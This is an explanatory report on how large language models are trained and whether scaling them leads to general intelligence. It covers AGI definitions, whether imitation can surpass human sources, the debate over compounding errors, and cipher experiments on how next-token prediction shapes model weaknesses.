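# Whether large language models lead in a straight line to general intelligence, and how their training differs from human learning

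## How language models are trained and what the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple calculations. Its developers train it first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual tasks, although researchers dispute the exact definition. They also disagree about whether developing LLMs further along present lines will lead to AGI. Much of this disagreement is about learning. An LLM begins by learning from text that people have already written, whereas a person usually learns a task by attempting it, seeing the result and adjusting.

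### Predicting the next token

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 128,000 entries in the models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). During training, developers feed in existing text and compare the model's probabilities with the token that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the next token.

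*Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the limits of LLMs, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A model should assign a high probability to next words like "expected" and "deserved", and a very low one to "grapes". If the next word in the text is "expected", the penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to "expected" and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 4.61 if p was 0.01, 2.30 if p was 0.1, 0.69 if p was 0.5, and zero only if p was 1.

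Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the general form, the cross-entropy loss, which in slightly different notation is L = −Σ t(i) log q(i). The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, q(i) is the predicted probability of token i, and t(i) is 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, so only the actual token's term remains. Losses add up along a text. If the model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, their total loss is 3.00 and their average loss is 1.50. The total equals −log 0.05, where 0.05 is the probability the model gave to the pair. Lowering the average loss therefore makes the training text as a whole more probable, which is how *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the objective.

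Training changes the weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A separate program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it (gradient descent). The correction is larger where the prediction was worse. The upward push on the actual token's raw score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that token, so the push is 0.9 for a token given 0.1 and 0.5 for one given 0.5. The correction also pushes down the score of every other token, in proportion to the probability the network gave it.

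"Deserved" would have been just as good a word in the example, but when the text has "expected", assigning probability to "deserved" does not lower the loss. If similar sentences continued with "expected" in 60% of cases and "deserved" in 40%, a model would reach the lowest possible average loss (0.67) by giving them probabilities of exactly 0.6 and 0.4. Next-token prediction is imitation in the sense that a model gets the best score by matching how often each continuation appears in the texts. The loss includes no separate test of whether a sentence is true or helpful.

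### From pretraining to use

Developers call the first and broadest run of this task pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes as "knowledge without behavior". A base model can continue almost any text, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. People wrote most of the material, so this stage trains the model to imitate people.

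Pretraining also takes up most of the training time, at least where outsiders can check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions of an entire model family. Training their model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with about 47 days for pretraining and its extensions and about 9 for everything afterwards. The split may well be different for commercial models.

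In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model on them, applying the same loss as before to the response tokens. The model is still learning to imitate text, but people have not always written that text. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned on machine-generated examples with long written-out chains of reasoning.

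*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which shows the model examples of good answers, from reinforcement learning (RL), which gives it feedback on answers it produced itself. The source of this feedback varies. In RL from human feedback, workers compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second model trained on their choices then does the scoring. Because human preferences determine which of the model's own responses count as good, this stage falls somewhere between imitating people and learning independently of them.

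For mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results, developers don't need that second model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its RL data had an unambiguous automatic check, so there was no need for a learned judge whose errors might swamp the training signal. DeepSeek uses an algorithm that compares groups of attempts. In a simplified case, the model tries a problem eight times and a checking program finds two answers right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable.

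People still choose the problems and write the checks for the answers, but the model has no human solution to copy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that patterns of reasoning arise in such training without anyone programming them. *What Broke & Why* stresses that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. In the case above, eight wrong answers would all score exactly the average, so the model would learn nothing from them. The two observations are compatible, but the first suggests that RL can take a model further beyond its pretraining than the second does.

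The order of the stages varies. Ettinger and colleagues also ran RL directly on their base model, without fine-tuning it first. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with fine-tuning and then RL. It then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' probabilities on text that the single model had generated. This last step, called distillation, is also imitation, but of models that had learned partly by trial and error. "Trained to imitate people" is therefore a fair description of pretraining but not of the whole process.

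Developers normally leave the weights unchanged after training. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from an AI news outlet, calls them "frozen in time". When the model is in use, everything specific to the situation has to reach it through its context, the text made up of the user's prompt, the conversation so far, and whatever tools return. If the model writes a request to search the web or run a program, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains to techniques that use more computing power on such steps, in addition to the gains from larger models.

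Researchers call this kind of adaptation, in which the weights do not change, in-context learning. For example, a prompt may contain five customer letters, each with the category a clerk assigned to it, and a sixth letter without one. The model can often pick up the clerk's scheme and apply it to the sixth letter, but it does not retain the scheme in a new session without the examples. Whether "learning" is the right word is contested. *Future of AI*, a chapter in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, holds that models retrieve small functions memorised in training and reapply them to the case at hand. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the similar possibility that the examples help the model recall something it already knows rather than teach it a new concept.

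### Three definitions of AGI

Whether LLMs lead to AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't depend on how a system acquired its abilities. A system that had to be trained separately for every occupation, at enormous expense, would still count as AGI once it could outperform humans at most of that work.

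François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects that approach because developers who know the task in advance can produce skill by building in as much knowledge, or supplying as much practice, as the task requires. The resulting performance reveals little about how the system would cope with a task they had not foreseen. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, taking into account how much the new tasks differ from familiar ones. A fair comparison has to start both sides from similar assumptions, and he proposes those that humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and space. Intelligence in this sense is a matter of degree and always relative to a range of tasks, so "general" can only mean something like human efficiency across the range of tasks humans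 can learn.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a long-established theory of human intelligence testing, it divides this standard into ten abilities worth 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, visual processing and the long-term storage of new memories. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The mathematics score rose from 4 to the full 10 points between the two models, but both scored zero for memory storage.

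*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because a high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory would score 90% and appear close to AGI. This objection affects how to judge a system's remaining distance from AGI, but not the threshold, which Hendrycks and colleagues set at 100%.

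The three definitions can give different results for the same system. Suppose a system does most paid work better than the people now employed to do it, but needed millions of practice runs for each occupation and retains nothing between sessions. It is AGI by the charter's outcome-based definition, but it is a poor learner by Chollet's measure and cannot score above 90% by profile. A system that could master any trade from a week of instruction, but had not yet learned one, would do very well by Chollet's measure but not yet meet the charter's definition.

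Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested a real claim against different definitions of AGI. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the profile and learning definitions, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that the systems actually replace labour. The individual verdicts should not carry much weight today, because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025 and a single author did all the scoring. The finding that the verdict depends on the definition is more durable.

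### What a "linear path" could mean

People who say that LLMs are, or are not, on a straight line to AGI may have any of four claims in mind:

- Steady scores: measured results improve at a regular rate as developers add data, computing power and time. The best-known support is the finding, which Pietsch reports, that prediction loss falls as a power law in each of model size, data and computing power.
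- Same recipe: pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, in larger amounts, are enough to reach AGI. Scores could rise steadily for years without this being true, if the tests leave out something that AGI requires.
- All together: abilities improve in step, so that progress in mathematics or programming is a fair sign of progress elsewhere. The profile of Hendrycks and colleagues counts against this for the years 2023 to 2025, when the total score doubled and memory storage stayed at zero.
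- No new idea: obstacles remain, but known methods can clear each of them. This claims less than "same recipe", because developers may rearrange the stages or add to them, as DeepSeek did with its specialists, without discovering any new principle.

The steady improvement in scores follows a power law, which is a straight line only on logarithmic axes. If prediction loss fell with the amount of data to the power of −0.1, for instance, halving the loss would take about a thousand times as much data. A steady fall in loss also does not produce an equally steady improvement at any particular task.

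Opponents in this debate often defend claims that can both be true. An article in Transformer finds little hard evidence that making models larger will stop working any time soon, which suggests that scores will keep rising. The same article quotes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who says that scaling LLMs will not by itself produce human-level AI. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says the field has returned to an "age of research" and so at least doubts that existing ideas are enough. Both could hold these views and still expect higher scores next year.

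### Two questions

Two questions underlie these claims, and they are easy to confuse. The first is whether training an LLM differs in kind from human learning. The second is whether that difference, if it exists, limits what such models can become.

The Yale Review essay argues that training on language alone will not suffice, because people actively seek information, intervene in the world and care about the consequences, whereas an LLM passively predicts tokens. It cites LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Taken literally, their sentence describes a model that has only been pretrained better than one that has since gone through RL. The essay's argument also needs the premise that a different way of learning cannot lead to the same ability.

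That premise looks doubtful for language. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares LLM training to sitting a baby in front of a browser that shows random web pages all day, with a technical manual as likely to come up as anything simpler. Children don't learn to talk that way, yet Amii also finds LLMs closer than ever to human-level language skills. So for language, training can clearly differ from human learning without producing the supposed limit. This does not show that other abilities will follow, since language is what the training data contain in abundance.

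How much the second question matters also depends on the definition of AGI. Under the outcome definition, inefficient learning matters only if it keeps a system from doing the work or makes training unaffordable. For Chollet, inefficient learning is itself a lack of intelligence, whatever the finished system can do.

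## Whether a model trained on human text is limited to human ability

Whether an LLM that begins by imitating people can become better than them depends on which of three things "imitation" means. Suppose a mathematician works on a proof for a year, discards nearly everything she tries and publishes ten pages. A model could produce pages like hers. It could copy how she arrived at them, including the guesses, checks and dead ends. Or it could predict the pages, by giving a high probability to each token she chose.

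Pretraining scores a model only on its predictions. Knowing how a writer searched for a result would help the model predict her next line, but text tends to record the result and leave out most of the search. It contains even less about how she learned from her failures. The model therefore has to reconstruct the missing work or find another way to predict the same tokens.

### Predicting a text and writing it

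Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the page picked the primes and multiplied them, which takes a computer almost no time. A model reads the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for very large numbers on ordinary computers. If a factor has a hundred digits and the model can only guess each digit, its total loss is about 230. A model that could factor would bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement far beyond the ability of the person who made the list.

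Ordinary prose can have the same asymmetry. Scientists report a result by writing down what happened, but a model that has read only the methods has to work out what would happen. People make slips without effort, but predicting a particular slip takes knowledge of the person. People revise some texts for hours, but a model has to predict each token of the final version in a fixed number of calculation steps. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, gives the example of doctors writing case notes on a new disease. They don't understand the disease and just record who has a cough and who later runs a fever. To predict the fevers accurately, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

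Yudkowsky concludes that the training task does not limit a model to human ability. He would also be surprised if a network that became good at the task thought as people do, because the task differs from that of being a person.

Even his critics accept that human ability isn't the upper limit on the task. But the difficulty of an objective doesn't show what a trained network has learned. One reply to the essay describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, yet a player who ignores it and picks at random still wins a third of the games. A model can likewise leave the primes unpredicted, with a negligible increase in average loss, and use its capacity on text that it can predict. How capable it becomes depends on its size, its design and which improvements gradient descent can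 reach in small steps.

Critics also reject Yudkowsky's comparison with people. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being a human. A reviewer writing beneath his essay objects that the task of being human doesn't stop at human ability either, since more intelligent people predict better and achieve more of their goals. A physicist who searches collision data for a new particle is also doing open-ended prediction, and nobody infers that physicists have unlimited ability. On this view, LLMs and people differ in the data they predict and the resources they have for predicting it.

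The conclusion about unfamiliar ways of thinking is less certain. No realistic predictor could predict people's random errors well, and the most efficient way to predict their systematic errors may be to reproduce the process that causes them. Researchers can test how much of a model's ability comes from copied human reasoning. They could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story, first directly and then after writing out how a careful person would reason about it. If the written reasoning improves the forecasts, part of the ability comes from following steps that people wrote down. The gains models get from writing out intermediate steps suggest that this part is not small. Human examples may therefore limit what a model can do in practice, even though the training objective sets no limit.

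The same reviewer adds that the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer train models only to predict human text. Recent models have produced new mathematical results, but they were also trained with reinforcement learning, so those results can't show what prediction alone would achieve.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

A direct test needs a field where researchers can measure the ability of both the model and its sources. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used chess. From about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023, the researchers selected training games for three models, limited to players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model had about 50 million weights and learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing the board, being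 told the rules or being rewarded for winning. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

Two chess models, one trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players.

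The gains appeared only at low temperature. Temperature is a setting that determines how a program picks moves from the model's probabilities. At 1, the program picks each move as often as its probability indicates, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the players face the same positions, a perfectly trained model's expected result at a temperature of 1 can't exceed that of the best player. The model's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected result is the average of their results.

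Picking the most probable move amounts to a vote. Suppose that in some position 40 of 100 players find the best move, and the other 60 split evenly among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, while near 0 it plays that move every time. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with weak players playing reasonably well until they blunder.

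A vote removes only the errors that people don't share. If 60 of the 100 players fall into the same trap, the model falls into it every time and does worse than its sources. This may be why the 1500 model gained nothing. In common positions, the moves of the higher-rated groups varied less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes slips. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and it rests on three groups of games. They could also measure variety only in positions that recur often, which leaves out most of the middlegame. They acknowledge that the experiment offers no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. A rating of 1500 is also modest, slightly below the weakest Stockfish level they used.

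In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways besides averaging that a model can surpass its sources. It can rely on whichever source knows the subject, or combine facts that no single source had all of. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs in which simulated experts described a network of invented facts. Even when each of 100 experts had only a fifth of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of the queries correctly, because the experts' errors were independent.

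People often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't always correct them. A model can still outperform each person it learned from if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, a cryptographer is the reverse, and each writes 90% of their text in their own field. A model that reproduces this mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in both fields, while each person averages 50% across the two.

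A model could surpass its sources by combining facts from them. If one source records where a woman works and another records which town the firm is in, a model that combines the two can name the town she works in, although neither source contains that answer. Abreu and colleagues built their two-step questions this way, and they report that a model surpasses its sources only if the sources differ enough from each other.

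### Copying over many steps

Long tasks raise a further problem, because each step depends on the ones before it. In imitation learning, where a program learns to act from recorded behaviour, the recordings show only situations the expert encountered. A program learning to drive this way has few examples of how to get back from the edge of the road, because the expert was rarely there. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can therefore compound. If a learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, and a wrong step costs at most 1, the extra cost over T steps can be of the order of εT².

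For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10, whereas εT is only 0.1. A learner that never recovers from an error completes all 100 steps correctly in about 90% of runs. In the other runs, it gets every step wrong from its first mistake onward, so on average about half the steps in those runs are wrong. Across all runs, it averages about 4.9 mistakes, nearly fifty times εT. If the task is twice as long, the average rises to about 19.

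The remedy is to have the expert correct the learner in situations that the learner's own actions led to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with an algorithm called DAgger. In each of many rounds, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far.

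The cost is then of the order of uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. In the example, the cost is about 0.1 if u = 1. If one wrong action spoils every later step, u can be as large as T, and the correction may not help.

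Pretraining is closer to copying from recordings, because its texts rarely include corrections of the model's own mistakes. Some later stages resemble DAgger. In DeepSeek's distillation, for instance, the specialist models served as the correcting expert for text that the final model had written.

Copying from recordings doesn't always bring the quadratic penalty, however. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners that use the logarithmic loss, as next-token prediction does. In the most favourable case, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the expert's policy, or complete rule of behaviour, is among those the learner can choose from, and the learner uses the same weights at every step. The shortfall against the expert is then at most of the order of T·log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of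 policies available. This bound grows only linearly with T, and if each run counts simply as a success or a failure, it doesn't depend on T. If the learner has to learn a separate rule for each step, the bound is quadratic again.

These results are compatible with the older bound, which assumes a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead start from a given number of demonstrations and analyse the learner's behaviour over whole runs. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, learners did no worse as the runs got longer. Simplified tests on text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

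Human text only partly meets these conditions. An LLM uses the same weights for every token, but writers continue the same passage in different ways. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary like this, the quadratic penalty can return unless mistakes are recoverable. No real network can exactly reproduce the process behind all its training text either, as Yudkowsky's primes illustrate. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that any objective of the next-token type amplifies error for learners that can't represent their source. In the worst case, the factor by which the learner falls short of the best available model grows at least in proportion to length. Errors could therefore compound in LLMs, but these worst-case results don't show how fast errors grow in a particular system.

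### LeCun's argument that errors compound

The best-known version of the worry is simpler. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, writes e for the probability that any one token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n,

which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts.

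Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and no error can be repaired. LeCun has acknowledged assuming independence. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, and his September 2025 slides state it next to the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

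The assumption that errors can't be repaired fails when models check their work. A model can write down a wrong intermediate result, find that it contradicts something else and replace it. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that the probability of error then rises and falls, which the formula does not allow. If a model corrects nine in ten errors, the rate of uncorrected errors drops from 0.01 to 0.001 per token, and 100 tokens come out right about 90% of the time.

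Catching a fixed share of errors only delays the decline. At 1,000 tokens, the figure is back to 37%. The decline stops if the model can also recover later from errors it missed at first. In Miranda's alternative to the formula, a model is either on track or off track at each step. Suppose that at each step it goes off track with probability 0.01 if it is on track, and returns with probability 0.1 if it is off. In the long run it is on track 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 91% of the time, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. Miranda proposes fitting both the formula and this alternative to systems whose output is checked by a strict program, but gives no results.

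Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) question whether the error rate is constant in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical turning points, depend on distant context, and that errors on the rest become negligible. Concentrating errors in fewer tokens changes little by itself. If 9 key tokens in every 100 account for the one expected error, each has an error rate of 11%, and the chance of getting all 9 right is 35%. Reliability over long texts improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this but have not fitted it to data. If the share stayed at about 9%, the figure they cite, the chance of an error-free text would still fall exponentially with length.

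Their evidence from voting is more persuasive. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. Many errors must therefore differ from one attempt to the next. Voting doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because the attempts then tend to fail in the same way.

Errors that are not independent can also accumulate faster than independent ones. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) finds this on repetitive tasks with one right answer, where accuracy collapses at lengths of roughly 10 to 300 items, far short of what fits in the context. Earlier mistakes may be part of the cause. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) raises the possibility that a network's internal state registers a wrong output, yet the model keeps producing similar output, as a predictor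 of flawed text would. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model in which the failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is the rate without earlier errors and c measures their effect. With illustrative values of q = 0.001 and c = 0.05, the rate reaches about 12.5% by the hundredth step.

### What long tasks show

Data on real tasks are a better guide than any of these formulas. Researchers estimate an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Under this model, the time horizon is the agent's half-life, and the horizon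 for 80% success is about a third as long.

Ord has since changed his mind, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later view that the risk declines as a task goes on. It also reports fits of the curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where S is the success rate on tasks of length t and s sets the time scale. A κ of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means falling risk. κ was estimated at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the success rate would be 0.1% with κ = 1, about 6% with κ = 0.6 and about 20% with κ = 0.37. By this measure, agents do better on long tasks than LeCun's formula implies, but their success rate still falls faster than people's.

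Such curves can't show how the risk of failure changes within a task, however, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's risk stayed constant throughout each task but was higher on some tasks than others. It would fail early on the hard tasks, and easy ones would make up most of its later successes, so the average risk would appear to fall. Running the same tasks many times can help distinguish this effect from a risk that actually falls during a task.

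*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how far correction can go under favourable conditions. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. It used separate LLM calls for each move, sampled several answers and took a vote, and it finished without an error. If one move in a thousand had gone wrong uncorrected, the chance of an error-free run would have been less than one in 10^455. So a system built from next-token predictors does not have to fail on long tasks. But the puzzle, unlike much real work, splits into small steps with definite right answers. A few moves also needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the samples sometimes shared an error.

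LeCun's wider case against LLMs doesn't depend on the formula. In May 2026, he argued on the podcast Unsupervised Learning that LLMs can't predict the consequences of their actions, can't plan and can't model the messy real world, according to the description of the episode, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). A system could correct every mistake in a long answer and still have all three weaknesses.

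## How the training objective shows in the way models do tasks

Next-token prediction doesn't limit a model to human ability, but it may still affect how the model does a task and where it goes wrong. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) started from the problem an LLM is trained to solve, predicted which tasks should be hard for it as a result, and then ran tests. ("Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it.) Many evaluations start instead from exams and psychological tests written for people, which can miss weaknesses that people don't have. McCoy and colleagues compare such weaknesses to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

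### Ciphers and the pull of likely text

Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode a message, you move each letter back by the same number of places. The procedure is the same for every shift and every message, so we would expect a person who can decode one message to manage the others. McCoy and colleagues predicted that three things would nevertheless affect an LLM's accuracy:

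- Task probability: a task that is rare in internet text should be harder than a common one of equal complexity.
- Output probability: a task should be harder when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text.
- Input probability: a task should sometimes be harder when the text supplied is unlikely, though they expected this to matter less often.

The prediction about outputs follows from Bayes' rule. Decoding means finding the message that is most probable given the cipher text, and

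P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the letters, and the second measures how likely that message is in English. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message except the correct one, so the second has no influence. A neural network rarely rules out every wrong message this way, so the second factor can still influence its answer.

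In one test of decoding rot-13, the right answer said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by one letter in rot-13, where "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq". Suppose the model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" by 9 to 1, but "changed" is 50 times as likely in such a sentence. Multiplied together, these odds favour "changed" by 50 to 9, so a model that picks the most probable answer will get the word wrong even though it read the letters mostly correctly.

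McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answers by taking sentences from a news service, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When they asked it to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. The largest difference was in swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, where accuracy ranged from 83% to 2%.

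Task probability also had large effects. In a large sample of web text, rot-13 is over 100 times as common as rot-12, because internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages at each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% at every other shift. At a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Several models were also much better at applying (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31, which has no particular use. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it was still noticeably better at 13.

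Input probability had little effect on most tasks. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, because a model can't work out a date from a name and must have seen the two together.

These scores are now out of date, and McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of the tasks were harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs couldn't do them. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy considerably, but the same pattern remained. The experiments also don't show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. They also didn't test people, who read likely sentences more easily and do better at tasks they have practised. They suspect that the effects are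 weaker in people, who can use working memory to apply an explicit rule, but their experiments can't confirm this.

### The same tests on reasoning models

If the training objective shapes a model's weaknesses, adding a second objective should change them. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, offered a way to test this, because its developers had also used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study on an early version of o1 and found that the prediction was partly true.

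In o1, the effect of task rarity nearly disappeared. Earlier models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at decoding rot-13 than rot-12 when the message was unlikely. On acronyms and ciphers, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, although its accuracy was almost the same.

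The effect of unlikely answers was more persistent. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both kinds, but the gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's. So reinforcement learning made the model much better at applying a rule to an unfamiliar case but did not remove its bias toward likely text. This bias could take effect while the model writes its reasoning or when it chooses between possible conclusions.

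Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested the same preference in a different way, with 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of nonsense words. In tests from the end of 2024, GPT-4o decoded texts with these accuracies:

| Shift | Real words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the difference to contamination, meaning that the training data included the encoded forms of common words. Their other results suggest a further explanation. When they asked GPT-4o to write out a table of which letter stands for which, nearly all its tables were usable, and every letter in those was correct. It could therefore state the rule correctly but made slips in applying it. If it got each letter right 97% of the time, it would decode a 40-letter nonsense text perfectly only about 30% of the time.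 With real words, a model can repair most slips, because usually only one English word fits. This would also explain why the famous shift of 3 gave no advantage on nonsense, where the three scores amount to 7, 10 and 8 texts out of 25.

A model's preference for likely text can also help. It leads to wrong answers when a message is unusual, but it corrects errors when the message is ordinary, as most messages are. A person who guesses a smudged word in a letter gets the same benefit and runs the same risk.

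Later work shows that models can have the knowledge to do a rare task and still need help with it. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which models generate task instructions from examples. On shift ciphers, the instructions helped most at the less common shifts, possibly because they covered what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. They also improved the results of some weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting.

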